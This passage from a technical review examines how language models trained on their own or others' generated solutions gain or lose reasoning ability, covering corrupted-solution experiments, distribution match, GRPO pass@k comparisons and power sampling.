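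One method also trains the model on its wrong solutions, teaching it to answer "no" when asked if they are correct. Calibration error was lower than with ordinary self-training for four of the six models, but higher for the smallest model in each family.

The same paper has some of the clearest evidence of selection. On MATH500, ordinary self-training raised the single-answer score of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 36.6% to 41.8% and that of the 8-billion-parameter model from 40.8% to 47.8%. With a vote over 30 samples, the smaller model scored 54.6% both before and after training, and the larger went from 58.0% to 57.8%. Voting without training improved both models more than training without voting. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, however, training raised the voted score from 39.6% to 48.8%.

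Uniform overconfidence is fairly easy to correct after training, because a single new temperature can lower all the confidences. It is harder to repair a model whose confidence ranks its answers poorly. In Sumit and colleagues' unfiltered loop, accuracy on 600 multiple-choice knowledge questions barely moved, from 57.3% to 56.7%, but accuracy on the 20% of answers the model was most confident in fell from 86.7% to 80.0%. Replacing half of the model's answers with human-written reference answers, a standard defence against this kind of decline, overcorrected and left the model heavily underconfident.

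Training on generated solutions does not always harm calibration. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) compared ordinary instruction-tuned models with models fine-tuned mainly on long solutions from stronger models. The models trained on these solutions were better calibrated on reasoning tests, but those with small-scale fine-tuning were often worse calibrated on factual questions.

### Rise and collapse

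Scores can fall sharply instead of leveling off. In Zhang's experiment, the model trained on unchecked solutions rose to 82.1% on GSM8K in the first round and fell to 73.2% by the fifth, while the model trained with the answer filter lost less than a point from its peak. Even a correct training signal does not guarantee this stability. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, used the plain policy-gradient method to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, rewarding it only for programs that passed their tests. In one run, the pass rate rose from 25% to 81% in the first 50 steps and was near zero by step 200.

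That curve comes from a single random seed and from pass rates logged during training, so some of the jump may reflect which problems each step drew. But the damage persisted. When Lin resumed training for 20 steps, the pass rate ended at 81% starting from the weights saved at step 50, and at zero starting from those saved at step 150. Lin's explanation is that training first strengthens useful habits the model already has, then narrows it around patterns that happened to earn rewards.

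Lin also ran chains of ten 20-step runs, each starting where the last one ended, with five seeds. In an average run of the 7-billion-parameter model, the pass rate peaked at 34% and ended at 17%, and most of the drop usually came in a single step. The final pass rate averaged 11.8%, compared with 25.0% for the untrained model. In separate tests, a penalty for moving away from a reference version of the model did not prevent collapse. Stopping each run soon after its expected peak and carrying forward the best weights raised the final pass rate to 22.2%, and a steadier reinforcement-learning method reached 20.7%. Both were still below the untrained model.

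It is less certain how much ability the models had lost. After five runs with no safeguard, they averaged 12.3% on one set of held-out Python problems, below the 37.7% of an untrained 32-billion-parameter model. But on another held-out set, models put through the same kind of chain of runs averaged 41.5%, above the larger model's 34.2%.

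## Training on damaged solutions: whether structure or correct content matters

Zhang's step checks removed solutions with bad arithmetic and appeared to raise scores, which suggests that training solutions need correct content. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, tested this by deliberately damaging solutions and measuring how much a model still gained from them. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on solutions from QwQ-32B-Preview, a stronger model that reasons at length before answering. Although this isn't self-training, a model's own solutions often contain similar errors.

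### Damage to content and damage to order

The training set contained 4,618 solutions to difficult competition problems, written by QwQ and filtered by a program that kept those with the right final answer. Each has a long stretch of thinking, in which QwQ tries an approach, expresses doubt and backtracks, followed by a clean write-up that ends with the answer.

Li and colleagues damaged the content in three ways. They replaced the solutions with an equal number that had wrong final answers. They changed digits at random, which produces nonsense such as 1 + 1 = 3. They also deleted sentences containing words like "wait" or "but", which often signal a change of mind.

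To damage the structure, they had another model divide the thinking into steps, starting a new one wherever QwQ changed direction or checked itself. They then shuffled or deleted some of the steps, or replaced them with steps from solutions to other problems. They left the write-up at the end intact.

The table gives the average score on four mathematics tests: MATH500, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 and OlympiadBench. The untrained model averaged 56.7%, and the model trained on undamaged solutions averaged 66.3%.

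| Damage | Smallest share | Middle share | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits replaced (20%, 50%, 100%) | 64.5 | 64.2 | 2.7 |
| Reflection words removed (20%, 50%, 100%) | 62.3 | 65.9 | 63.0 |
| Steps shuffled (33%, 67%, 100%) | 62.3 | 57.2 | 56.1 |
| Steps deleted (33%, 67%, 100%) | 62.3 | 53.5 | 49.5 |
| Steps from other problems (33%, 67%, 100%) | 63.7 | 52.0 | 44.5 |

Training on solutions with wrong final answers lowered the average score by 3.2 points, to 63.1%. Three AIME problems account for 2.5 of those points, because that test has only 30 problems and makes up a quarter of the average. Removing 20% of the reflection words lowered the score more than removing all of them, so differences of 3 points are probably within the noise.

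With 70% of the digits replaced, the model still scored 62.0%, but with all of them replaced it solved almost no problems. This is probably because, when 70% of digits are random, the right digit still appears 37% of the time (30% untouched and 7% by luck), while each wrong digit appears 7% of the time. A model that learns these frequencies still gives the right digit the highest probability. When every digit is random, the model learns to write random numbers. Correct numbers therefore matter, but the model can learn them from very noisy text.

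Heavier damage to the steps did more harm. Shuffling all of them erased the gain from training, and inserting steps from other problems left the model 12 points worse than before training. Deleting steps also shortens the solutions, which could explain part of the loss from deletion. Shuffling and inserting mostly preserve length, so length cannot explain the losses they caused.

### What structure means

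Structure in these experiments is the logical order of the steps. A check comes after the calculation it checks, and a new approach comes after an old one has failed. Shuffling a solution breaks this order but keeps its surface form, including its sentences, length and reflection words. If training had taught only surface form, shuffled solutions should have worked about as well as the originals.

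The models trained on damaged steps learned the surface form. After training on shuffled steps, over 92% of responses opened with a word like "Alternatively" or "Wait", although there was nothing yet to reconsider. After training on inserted steps, the model sometimes included a Case 2 without a Case 1. Both models wrote long answers full of apparent reflection, but neither beat the untrained model.

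Structure and content are harder to separate than the paper's subtitle, "Structure, not content, is what matters!", implies. A geometry step inserted into the solution of a counting problem makes the content wrong too, because it refers to a figure that the problem does not have. The amounts of damage are also hard to compare. Replacing half of the digits leaves every word in place, while shuffling two-thirds of the steps breaks most of the links between them. Scores were 62.3% to 63.7% with a third of the steps damaged, close to the 64.5% with a fifth of the digits replaced.

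The solutions also had to be long. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on short worked solutions from a public dataset, its average fell to 43.8%, 13 points below the untrained model. On AIME 2024, the untrained model used 825 tokens per answer, and the model trained on QwQ's solutions used 15,902. Much of the latter model's gain must come from writing far longer answers.

That extra work resembles repeated sampling inside a single answer. In another experiment, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 17,000 solutions from DeepSeek-R1, another strong reasoning model. On OlympiadBench, the trained model did about as well with one answer per problem (pass@1) as the untrained model did with 2 to 16 samples when one correct sample was enough (pass@2 to pass@16). An 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which solved under 10% of the problems even with eight samples, gained little from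 the same training. Both results suggest that the training mainly taught models to search, in one response, among approaches they could already produce.

The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme result by Yang and colleagues (2025), who substantially raised reasoning scores by training on just ten examples with corrupted content. Ten examples can hardly teach mathematics, so the gain probably came from imitating a way of answering. This fits Li and colleagues' results if that way of answering includes trying, checking and starting again in a sensible order.

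### Solutions written by people and by models

Li and colleagues damaged solutions from a single source, whereas *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) compared solutions from different sources. A 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model wrote 64 solutions to each training problem, and the researchers picked one with a right final answer and one with a wrong one. They then fine-tuned smaller models on the right-answer set, the wrong-answer set, or human-written solutions. For MBPP's programming tasks, a wrong solution is a program that runs but fails at least one test.

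| Test and trained model | Human-written | Model-written, wrong | Model-written, right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Gemma 2 2B | 29 | 40 | 38 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B | 39 | 59 | 58 |
| MATH500, Gemma 2 2B | 17 | 19 | 23 |
| MATH500, Gemma 2 9B | 30 | 32 | 34 |
| MBPP, Gemma 2 2B | 22 | 26 | 29 |
| MBPP, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28 | 45 | 47 |
| Countdown, Gemma 2 2B | – | 16 | 36 |

Training on wrong model-written solutions beat training on correct human-written ones in every row that has both. On MATH500 the advantage is 2 points, or ten problems, which is too few to rule out chance. Every score is also the best one reached during a training run. The GSM8K advantages of 11 and 20 points are much harder to dismiss. They are consistent with Yu, Jiang and colleagues' MetaMath experiments, in which Llama 2 learned about as well from wrong GPT-3.5-Turbo solutions as from human-written ones.

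The human-written solutions were also a weak baseline. After training on them, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma scored 17% on MATH500, the same as it had scored before training with four worked examples in the prompt.

Chandra and colleagues' main explanation is distribution match, meaning that a model learns more from text close to what it would write itself. Fine-tuning on unfamiliar text must change the weights a good deal just to reproduce the wording, and those changes can disturb existing skills. They estimated the match from the loss at the start of training, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives each token. On MATH, the loss was 0.86 for the human-written solutions and 0.57 for the correct model-written ones, which correspond to probabilities of about 42% and 57% for a typical token.

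A match alone is not enough, as another experiment in the same paper shows. Chandra and colleagues had the 27-billion-parameter Gemma write solutions with invented formulas and false lemmas, then mixed them into the set of solutions with right answers.

| Share of fully flawed solutions | MATH500, Gemma 2 2B | Loss at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23 | 0.57 |
| 25% | 18 | 0.55 |
| 50% | 14 | 0.59 |
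| 75% | 12 | 0.58 |
| 100% | 8 | 0.59 |

The loss hardly changes across the five sets, so they all match the model about equally well, and the 15-point fall in score must come from the errors. Trained only on flawed solutions, the model scored below the 12% it had reached before training, without worked examples.

Ordinary wrong solutions are much less wrong than these damaged ones. When Chandra and colleagues read ten wrong-answer solutions from Gemma, six had only minor problems. Of ten right-answer solutions, four had fundamental flaws. One of those four was for a problem about counting the ways a student can choose four courses out of six, including English and at least one of two mathematics courses. Gemma split the choices into overlapping cases, counted some of them twice, and reached the correct answer, 9, by luck. The final answer is therefore only a rough guide to how many good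 steps a solution contains, which helps explain why training on wrong-answer solutions instead of right-answer ones often does so little harm.

Correct answers mattered far more on Countdown, the number puzzle. The small Gemma model scored 36% after training on solutions with right answers, compared with 16% after training on solutions with wrong answers by the same writer. The other two models showed the same pattern.

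Model-written solutions could also beat human-written ones for other reasons. For example, they may spell out steps that a textbook author would skip, which would help a small model whatever its own style. Yu and colleagues warn in their survey that length, reasoning structure, problem difficulty and the choice of writer usually change together in such studies, so the effect of each is hard to isolate. They also cite a finding that stronger models do not always write better training solutions, and that direct, deductive solutions can be better for training than ones that branch in many directions.

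### A model's own solutions against a stronger model's

If training text works best when it matches the model's own distribution, a model's own solutions should be the best training text. *Hint Tuning* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared such solutions with ones from DeepSeek-R1. The method aims to make a reasoning model answer more briefly. It finds how much of each of the model's long solutions a simpler sibling model needs to see before it reaches the right answer. The reasoning model then trains on the shortened version, or on the whole solution if the sibling never succeeds.

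The tests were AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025, a university-run competition for school students, with 30 problems each.

| Training solutions | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3 | 40.0 |
| 1,000 of the model's own | 50.0 | 53.3 |
| Only the 421 with right answers | 43.3 | 33.3 |
| 1,000 from DeepSeek-R1 | 43.3 | 26.7 |
| 1,000 from another outside source | 46.6 | 50.0 |

Fan and colleagues conclude that self-generated solutions work better than those of a stronger model, and that filtering by answer discards useful reasoning. The evidence for both conclusions is weak. The model's own solutions beat DeepSeek-R1's by two problems on AIME and eight on HMMT, but they beat the other outside set by only one problem on each. Every kind of training lowered the AIME score by at least seven problems. The untrained scores suggest that the model was the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3. For that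 model, the paper's main results, which average 16 answers per problem, show the same method scoring 32.7% on HMMT, compared with 53.3% in this experiment. The 421 correct solutions were also less than half as much data as the unfiltered set, so that comparison can't separate the effect of filtering from the effect of having less data.

### Rewriting solutions in the model's own style

A cleaner test of distribution match changes the wording of solutions but not their reasoning. Chandra and colleagues had the 27-billion-parameter Gemma paraphrase the human-written MATH solutions without adding details. Training on the paraphrases raised the 2-billion-parameter Gemma from 17% to 20% on MATH500 and the 9-billion-parameter one from 30% to 37%. For the 9-billion-parameter model, this worked better even than training on right-answer solutions that the 27-billion-parameter Gemma had written itself.

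However, the match improved only slightly. Perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss, fell from 3.996 for the originals to 3.873 for the paraphrases. A perplexity of 4 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Either perplexity is a poor measure of match, as Chandra and colleagues partly concede when they call it indirect, or the paraphrases helped in some other way, perhaps by explaining the steps more clearly.

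Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Adapt SFT Data for Better Reasoning Generalization*, trained the rewriter itself. A copy of the target model reads a problem with its existing solution and writes its own version, and reinforcement learning rewards versions that are both correct and typical of the model. To measure how typical a version is, they compute the probability p that a fixed reference model gives each token, and add up the logarithms of those below 0.5:

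S = Σ log p, over tokens with p < 0.5.

The training then multiplies the reward by e^(β·min(0, S − T)), where T is an allowance for surprising tokens and β sets how fast the reward shrinks beyond it. A version with few surprising tokens keeps its full reward, and one with many loses nearly all of it. A right answer in a non-standard format earns half the reward, so the training also improves surface form.

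The trained rewriter then converted the whole training set, which came from the harder MATH problems. The researchers fine-tuned the target model on the result and tested it on school arithmetic, logic and programming.

| Average over six tests | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.6 | 41.1 |
| Original solutions | 46.1 | 37.4 |
| Self-Taught Reasoner | 56.5 | 41.4 |
| Rewritten solutions | 58.4 | 44.9 |

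Fine-tuning on the original solutions lowered scores substantially, while fine-tuning on the rewritten ones raised them slightly. One test, Web of Lies, has a large effect on the averages. Its questions have yes-or-no answers, so guessing gives about 50%, yet the Qwen3 model trained on the original solutions scored 20.2%. A score that far below chance suggests that the model often failed to state an answer the grader could read. Without this test, fine-tuning on the rewritten solutions raises the Qwen3 model's average score by 1.6 points instead of 2.8.

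When Sun and colleagues removed the match term from the reward, the Qwen3 average fell only to 56.9%, still nearly 11 points above training on the originals. Most of the gain therefore came from having the model restate each solution in its own words. This still fits the distribution-match explanation, since anything the model writes is fairly typical of it. Both models are very small, and larger ones may cope better with unfamiliar text.

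### Reasoning habits that self-training needs

Training a model only on text it would write anyway is limited if the model lacks useful habits. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* with two 3-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2. The task was Countdown, which involves combining given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores, but after the same reinforcement learning on their own attempts, Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%.

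The researchers had GPT-4o-mini look for four habits in the models' solutions:

- verification, which means checking an intermediate result
- backtracking, or abandoning an approach that is not working
- subgoal setting, which breaks a problem into smaller targets
- backward chaining, or working back from the target, for instance by looking for a number that divides it.

Qwen showed all four behaviors far more often than Llama before any training, and its score rose as checking and backtracking became more common. Gandhi and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning can strengthen only what already appears in successful attempts, so a model that never backtracks gets no reward for backtracking.

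To test whether missing habits explained Llama's weaker improvement, the researchers taught it those habits before reinforcement learning. This priming was a small amount of fine-tuning on Countdown solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to display chosen habits. After priming on solutions with backtracking, Llama improved as much as Qwen. Two controls used solutions with empty reasoning, one of them padded with placeholder text to the length of the real solutions. Llama's accuracy then stayed at about 30% to 35%, so longer output alone did not help.

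Gandhi and colleagues found that priming with only incorrect solutions worked as well as priming with correct ones, provided the incorrect solutions showed the same habits. Chandra and colleagues found that correct Countdown solutions were twice as effective for training as wrong ones, but they tested their models straight after fine-tuning. After priming, Gandhi and colleagues' models were trained further with a reward for right answers, so priming had only to supply the habits, and the later training could correct the arithmetic.

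Gandhi and colleagues also tried to teach Llama the four habits with general mathematical text. They selected web pages that showed the habits, had a larger model rewrite them as questions, thoughts and answers, and continued Llama's pretraining with 8.3 million tokens of this text. Llama then matched Qwen on Countdown. Training on the same amount of rewritten text from pages with few of the habits brought little improvement.

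These experiments are good evidence that the habits cause later improvement on Countdown, where the natural method is to try combinations and drop those that fail. When priming included all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and checking but weakened the other two, so the habits were not equally useful even on this task. Different habits may well be useful for a task such as writing software.

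### What reflection adds after the first answer

Reasoning models do a lot of backtracking and checking, often called reflection. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how often reflection changes the outcome. They collected 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models on five mathematics tests, and used a language model to mark every place where a solution reached a possible final answer. They counted everything after the first such answer as reflection. People who checked a sample of the marks judged 94% of them correct.

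More than 90% of these reflections kept the answer the model already had, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection took between 16.8% and 47.8% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

Models still improved more when trained on solutions with more reflection. Kang and colleagues cut off long solutions at different points, from the first appearance of an answer to the sixth, then had the original writer finish each one. They kept every training set at 28 million tokens, so the sets with longer solutions covered fewer problems. On average, two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters scored 4.05 points higher after training on the six-answer solutions than on the one-answer solutions. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points, and the models' own reflection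 for 0.3.

Kang and colleagues suggest that a solution with more reflection shows several routes to the same answer, which helps the model choose a good route at the start. Their experiment on self-correction suggests that the corrections themselves are not what helps. They varied the share of training solutions in which the writer fixed a wrong answer from 0% to 100%. Llama's accuracy stayed between 25.6% and 27.3% and Qwen's between 43.1% and 44.8%, with no trend. The models did not get better at fixing their own wrong answers.

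This is consistent with backtracking being important on Countdown. Kang and colleagues count reflection only from the first complete answer onward, so dropping three bad approaches before reaching an answer does not qualify as reflection. A Countdown player does most of the useful backtracking before that first answer.

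## Whether reinforcement learning reaches answers the original model could not

Gandhi and colleagues argued that reinforcement learning can strengthen only what already appears in a model's successful attempts. If so, a model trained this way should rarely solve a problem that the original model would fail to solve no matter how many times it tried.

Reinforcement learning with checkable answers closely resembles the Self-Taught Reasoner. The main differences are that it also lowers the probability of wrong solutions and draws new samples after each update.

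Most of the experiments below use a method called GRPO. The model writes a group of solutions to one question, and each earns a reward r of 1 if its answer is correct and 0 if not. The push on each solution is proportional to its advantage,

A = (r − average r in the group) / (standard deviation of r in the group).

If two of eight solutions are right, each right one has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. If the model solves a question once in 100 tries, only about 8% of groups of eight will contain a right solution.

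### Curves that cross

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming, and geometry problems with diagrams. The models included Qwen2.5 versions with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B. In all three areas, the trained model solved more problems when each model had one or a few attempts per problem, but the original model caught up and usually overtook it when both had tens or hundreds. With 128 attempts per problem on Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the original 32-billion-parameter model's success rate was about 9 percentage points higher than the trained model's.

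The gap grew with training, as the table shows for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on 2,000 olympiad-level problems from the Omni-MATH set. The researchers tested it on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH500.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
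| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

After 450 steps of reinforcement learning, the model solved about 43 fewer of the 821 Omni-MATH problems within 256 attempts than the original model did, although its first attempts were right almost three times as often. On MATH500 it solved four fewer, a difference that could easily be noise.

Yue and colleagues also listed which problems each model could solve at all. Of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, the original model solved 23 and the trained model solved 19, all of which the original had also solved. In a block of LiveCodeBench programming problems, the original solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including only one that the original had not.

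The AIME lists are weaker evidence than they seem because a model can guess the answers. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and the researchers drew up to 1,024 samples per problem. That many random guesses would include the right answer 64% of the time. The researchers removed the problems that the original model sometimes got right without writing any steps, and the curves still crossed on the 18 that remained. They also read solutions to the six hardest of these. The original model had a sound solution to five, and the trained model to four. The programming result doesn't have this weakness, because a guessed program almost never passes its tests.

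Lower variety explains part of the crossing. When the researchers raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the original's, its scores at large k rose a little but still trailed the original's. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) predicts that the losses fall on problems the original model rarely solves. On such problems, training can commit the model to a common wrong approach before any sample contains a right solution. Under GRPO, a group of samples that are all wrong produces no update of its own, so the commitment presumably comes from updates on other questions, which change the same weights.

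Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen2.5 specialised in mathematics, with a copy trained on long solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. The copy was clearly ahead at every k, whereas reinforcement learning on the same starting model gave no such lead. Yue and colleagues attribute the difference to reasoning patterns in DeepSeek-R1's solutions that the model's own samples did not contain.

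### How training can help without adding information

The theory of sharpening is one explanation for why training on a model's own output can help at all. Huang and colleagues, a different group from the one that trained PaLM on its own votes, argue that the gain is in computation rather than knowledge. Scoring a finished solution takes little compute, because the model only has to multiply its token probabilities together. Finding the highest-scoring solution is NP-hard in the worst case, so no known method does it quickly for every problem.

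A self-reward is any score that a model gives its own solutions, such as the solution's probability, the model's stated confidence, or its verdict as a judge. Sharpening means training the model until it mostly writes the solutions with the highest self-reward. One method draws N samples per question, keeps the one with the highest self-reward and fine-tunes on it. If a good solution has a probability of 2%, it takes 50 attempts on average to get it from the model. After training has raised the probability to 40%, two or three attempts are enough, but the original model could already write that solution.

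Huang and colleagues prove that fine-tuning a model on the most probable of its sampled solutions works when the original model is likely enough to produce its best solutions that they appear in the samples, a condition they call coverage. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual solutions can succeed without coverage. In their experiments across seven models and six tasks, picking the most probable of 50 samples often beat greedy decoding, and fine-tuning on the samples picked this way also raised scores.

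The theory guarantees only that the model will write solutions it already scores highly. Whether they are correct depends on the model and the question.

### The power distribution and low temperature

The opening section's example squared the probabilities of three final answers. The power distribution does the same to whole solutions, with any power α greater than 1. If p(s) is the original probability of a solution s, its new probability is

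p(s)^α / Σ p(s′)^α,

where the sum runs over all possible solutions s′.

*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) shows that a kind of reinforcement learning would also produce the power distribution if it ran to completion. The reward r(s) is log p(s), and a penalty of strength β discourages moving away from the original model. The best possible result has probabilities proportional to p(s)·e^(r(s)/β). With r(s) = log p(s), this becomes p(s)^(1 + 1/β), which is the power distribution with α = 1 + 1/β. Training and sampling can therefore sharpen the model toward the same distribution.

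Sampling at low temperature differs from sampling from the power distribution because it applies the power to one token at a time. Suppose a solution can open with approach A, which has one continuation, or approach B, which has three. The full solution using A has a probability of 40%, and each of the three using B has 20%. With α = 2, the power distribution gives A a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and B a weight of 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, so A is sampled 57% of the time. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities of the opening move alone, which gives A a weight of 0.16 and B a weight of 0.6² = 0.36, so A is sampled only 31% of the time.

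In this example, the odds of A are three times higher under the power distribution. Tomihari and Sato give the general formula for that factor, which depends on how widely the probability spreads over the possible continuations of each token. Next-token probabilities alone are not enough to compute it, so sampling from the power distribution takes a lot of computation.

### Sharpening without training

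Karan and Du's *Reasoning with Sampling* approximates the power distribution with α = 4. The method writes a solution in blocks of 192 tokens. After each block, it goes back to a random point, rewrites everything from there, and keeps either the old or the new version, favouring the one to which the original model assigns a higher probability. It does this ten times per block, so generating a typical MATH500 answer takes nearly nine times as many tokens as usual.

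They compared this with GRPO training on the MATH training problems. The scores are for single answers.

| | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, original | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, original | 40.0 | 21.3 | 27.3 |
| Low temperature | 47.8 | 58.5 | 29.3 |
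| Power sampling | 50.8 | 73.2 | 36.4 |
| GRPO | 40.6 | 13.4 | 35.9 |

For the Qwen model, power sampling came within 4 points of reinforcement learning with GRPO on math, the subject GRPO had trained on, and beat it on programming. Lowering the temperature alone produced 19.4 of the 28.9 points that GRPO gained on MATH500, with no extra computation. Most of GRPO's gain there came from making the model less random. The Phi comparison is less informative because GRPO barely changed that model's MATH500 score and made its programming worse. With several attempts per problem, power sampling also did better than GRPO, whose solutions were less varied.

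Talwar, Nemeth and Moss tested the explanation behind these results in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs*. They found that the published samplers never reach the power distribution with realistic amounts of computation. In practice, Karan and Du's method accepts almost any rewrite that is more probable and rejects the rest. In another method, which runs 64 drafts in parallel, the surviving drafts all descended from just six of them. A much simpler procedure, which kept the most probable 4 of 16 drafts every 64 tokens and copied them, scored 70.0% on MATH500 with the original Qwen2.5-7B. One of the more complex samplers scored 70.6%.

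The researchers then trained models to match the power distribution directly, using the reward that Tomihari and Sato describe. Here "best of 16" means picking, from 16 drafts, the one with the highest average token probability.

| | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MATH500 | GPQA | Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 73.1 | 35.9 | 38.9 | 29.1 |
| Low temperature | 75.4 | 35.1 | 41.7 | 29.4 |
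| Best of 16 | 77.0 | 36.5 | 43.8 | 28.7 |
| Trained to match | 78.4 | 41.0 | 43.6 | 29.2 |

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gained 5 points on each test, or about ten questions on GPQA. Phi did no better than with the selection method that takes little compute. The original Qwen2.5-7B, which had no instruction training, collapsed into answers that were far too short, the same failure that He and colleagues saw when they rewarded total probability. The inexact samplers avoid this collapse only because they don't sample accurately from their target distribution.

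Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, worked out when sharpening helps. If P is the chance that a sampled solution is correct, then

dP/dα = P(1 − P)·δ,

where δ is the average log-probability of correct solutions minus that of incorrect ones. A positive δ means that a little more sharpening helps, and a negative one means that it hurts. δ itself changes as α grows. Take the question from the opening section whose right answer has a probability of 35%, against 40% and 25% for two wrong ones. Squaring raises the right answer to 35.5%, the fourth power lowers it to 34%, and the eighth power to 25%. On 20 MATH500 questions, Xiao and colleagues found that the best α differed from one question to the next, and that using α = 4 for all of them cost 17 points compared with choosing the best value each time. A model trained with correct answers can learn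 how far to sharpen on each kind of question, which a fixed power cannot do.

Sharpening can even make more problems solvable in practice. When Talwar and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a mild α of 1.5, its pass@k at large k rose, because correct solutions that had been too rare to appear in the original model's samples became common enough to show up. But with α = 4, pass@k fell.

### Replies to the crossing curves

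One objection is that the original model's lead at large k comes from lucky answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) replaces pass@k with a stricter measure that counts a problem as solved only if a sample has both the right answer and sound reasoning. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning model judged each solution several times. On five mathematics tests, flawed solutions inflated the original model's ordinary pass@k, while the trained model scored well even when every judgment had to find the solution sound.

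This weakens the claim that training shrinks what a model can do in mathematics. It is weaker evidence that training adds anything, and it cannot explain the programming results. The judge may also favour the tidy layout that trained models tend to use. Yue and colleagues checked only a few problems by hand, and found sound reasoning about equally often before and after training.

Another way to respond to Yue and colleagues is to accept their result and change the training. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) address the all-wrong groups, from which a model learns nothing. In each of three rounds, they sample every training problem 256 times to measure its difficulty for the current model. They pick ten problems that the model solves only after many attempts and ten that it just fails to solve, and a stronger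 model writes solutions to these 20. After a short fine-tuning on those solutions, GRPO continues on problems near the edge of the model's ability. The table gives pass@256.

| | AIME 2024: original | GRPO alone | With curriculum | MATH500: original | GRPO alone | With curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 46.7 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 95.4 | 95.6 | 96.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.0 | 26.7 | 52.2 | 94.1 | 92.4 | 95.9 |
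| Qwen3-8B | 23.3 | 36.7 | 50.0 | 91.7 | 96.4 | 94.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 53.3 | 36.7 | 60.0 | 73.6 | 55.4 | 88.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 16.7 | 13.3 | 20.0 | 78.2 | 84.2 | 85.6 |

Averaged over these two tests and AIME 2025, the curriculum raised pass@256 by 9.8 points, while GRPO alone lowered it by 0.5. Cai and colleagues counted problems separately for each model and found 538 that the original models had failed to solve within 256 samples. After the curriculum, 226 of these became solvable.

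That count overstates the gain. A problem that a model solves on average once in 256 tries goes unsolved in 37% of runs of 256 samples, so sampling the original model again would have solved some of the 538. The trained models also failed 38 problems that the originals had solved, so the net gain is 188. The count of unsolved problems also doesn't fully match the paper's own scores. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the pass@256 figures imply about 53 unsolved problems, but the reported count is 86.

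Form probably accounts for part of the improvement too. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B scored 17.7% on MATH500 with one attempt in this study, but 34.5% in Yue and colleagues' study and 49.8% in Karan and Du's. The DeepSeek model, which reasons at length, scored 15.2%. Scores that low suggest that many answers were unfinished or unreadable, which training would also fix. These faults are unlikely to explain the whole improvement, because a model with 256 attempts should usually finish at least one readable answer.

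The new abilities also depended on solutions from a stronger model. There were only sixty, but Cai and colleagues chose them for exactly the problems where the model learned nothing from its own samples. The experiment therefore supports Yue and colleagues' point about stronger models as much as it answers their doubts about reinforcement learning. Longer training may remove the need for a stronger model. Tomihari and Sato cite work by Liu and colleagues (2025) in which models given prolonged reinforcement learning beat the original models even at large k, whereas in Yue and colleagues' runs of up to 450 steps, pass@256 fell as training went on.

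### Rewards decided by a coin toss

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) give surprising evidence that training can draw out abilities a model already has. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps, varying only the rule for rewarding solutions. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH500.

| A solution earns the reward if | Gain on MATH500, in points |
|---|---|
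| its answer is correct | 29.1 |
| it matches the original model's majority answer | 27.1 |
| it matches a majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| a coin lands heads | 21.4 |
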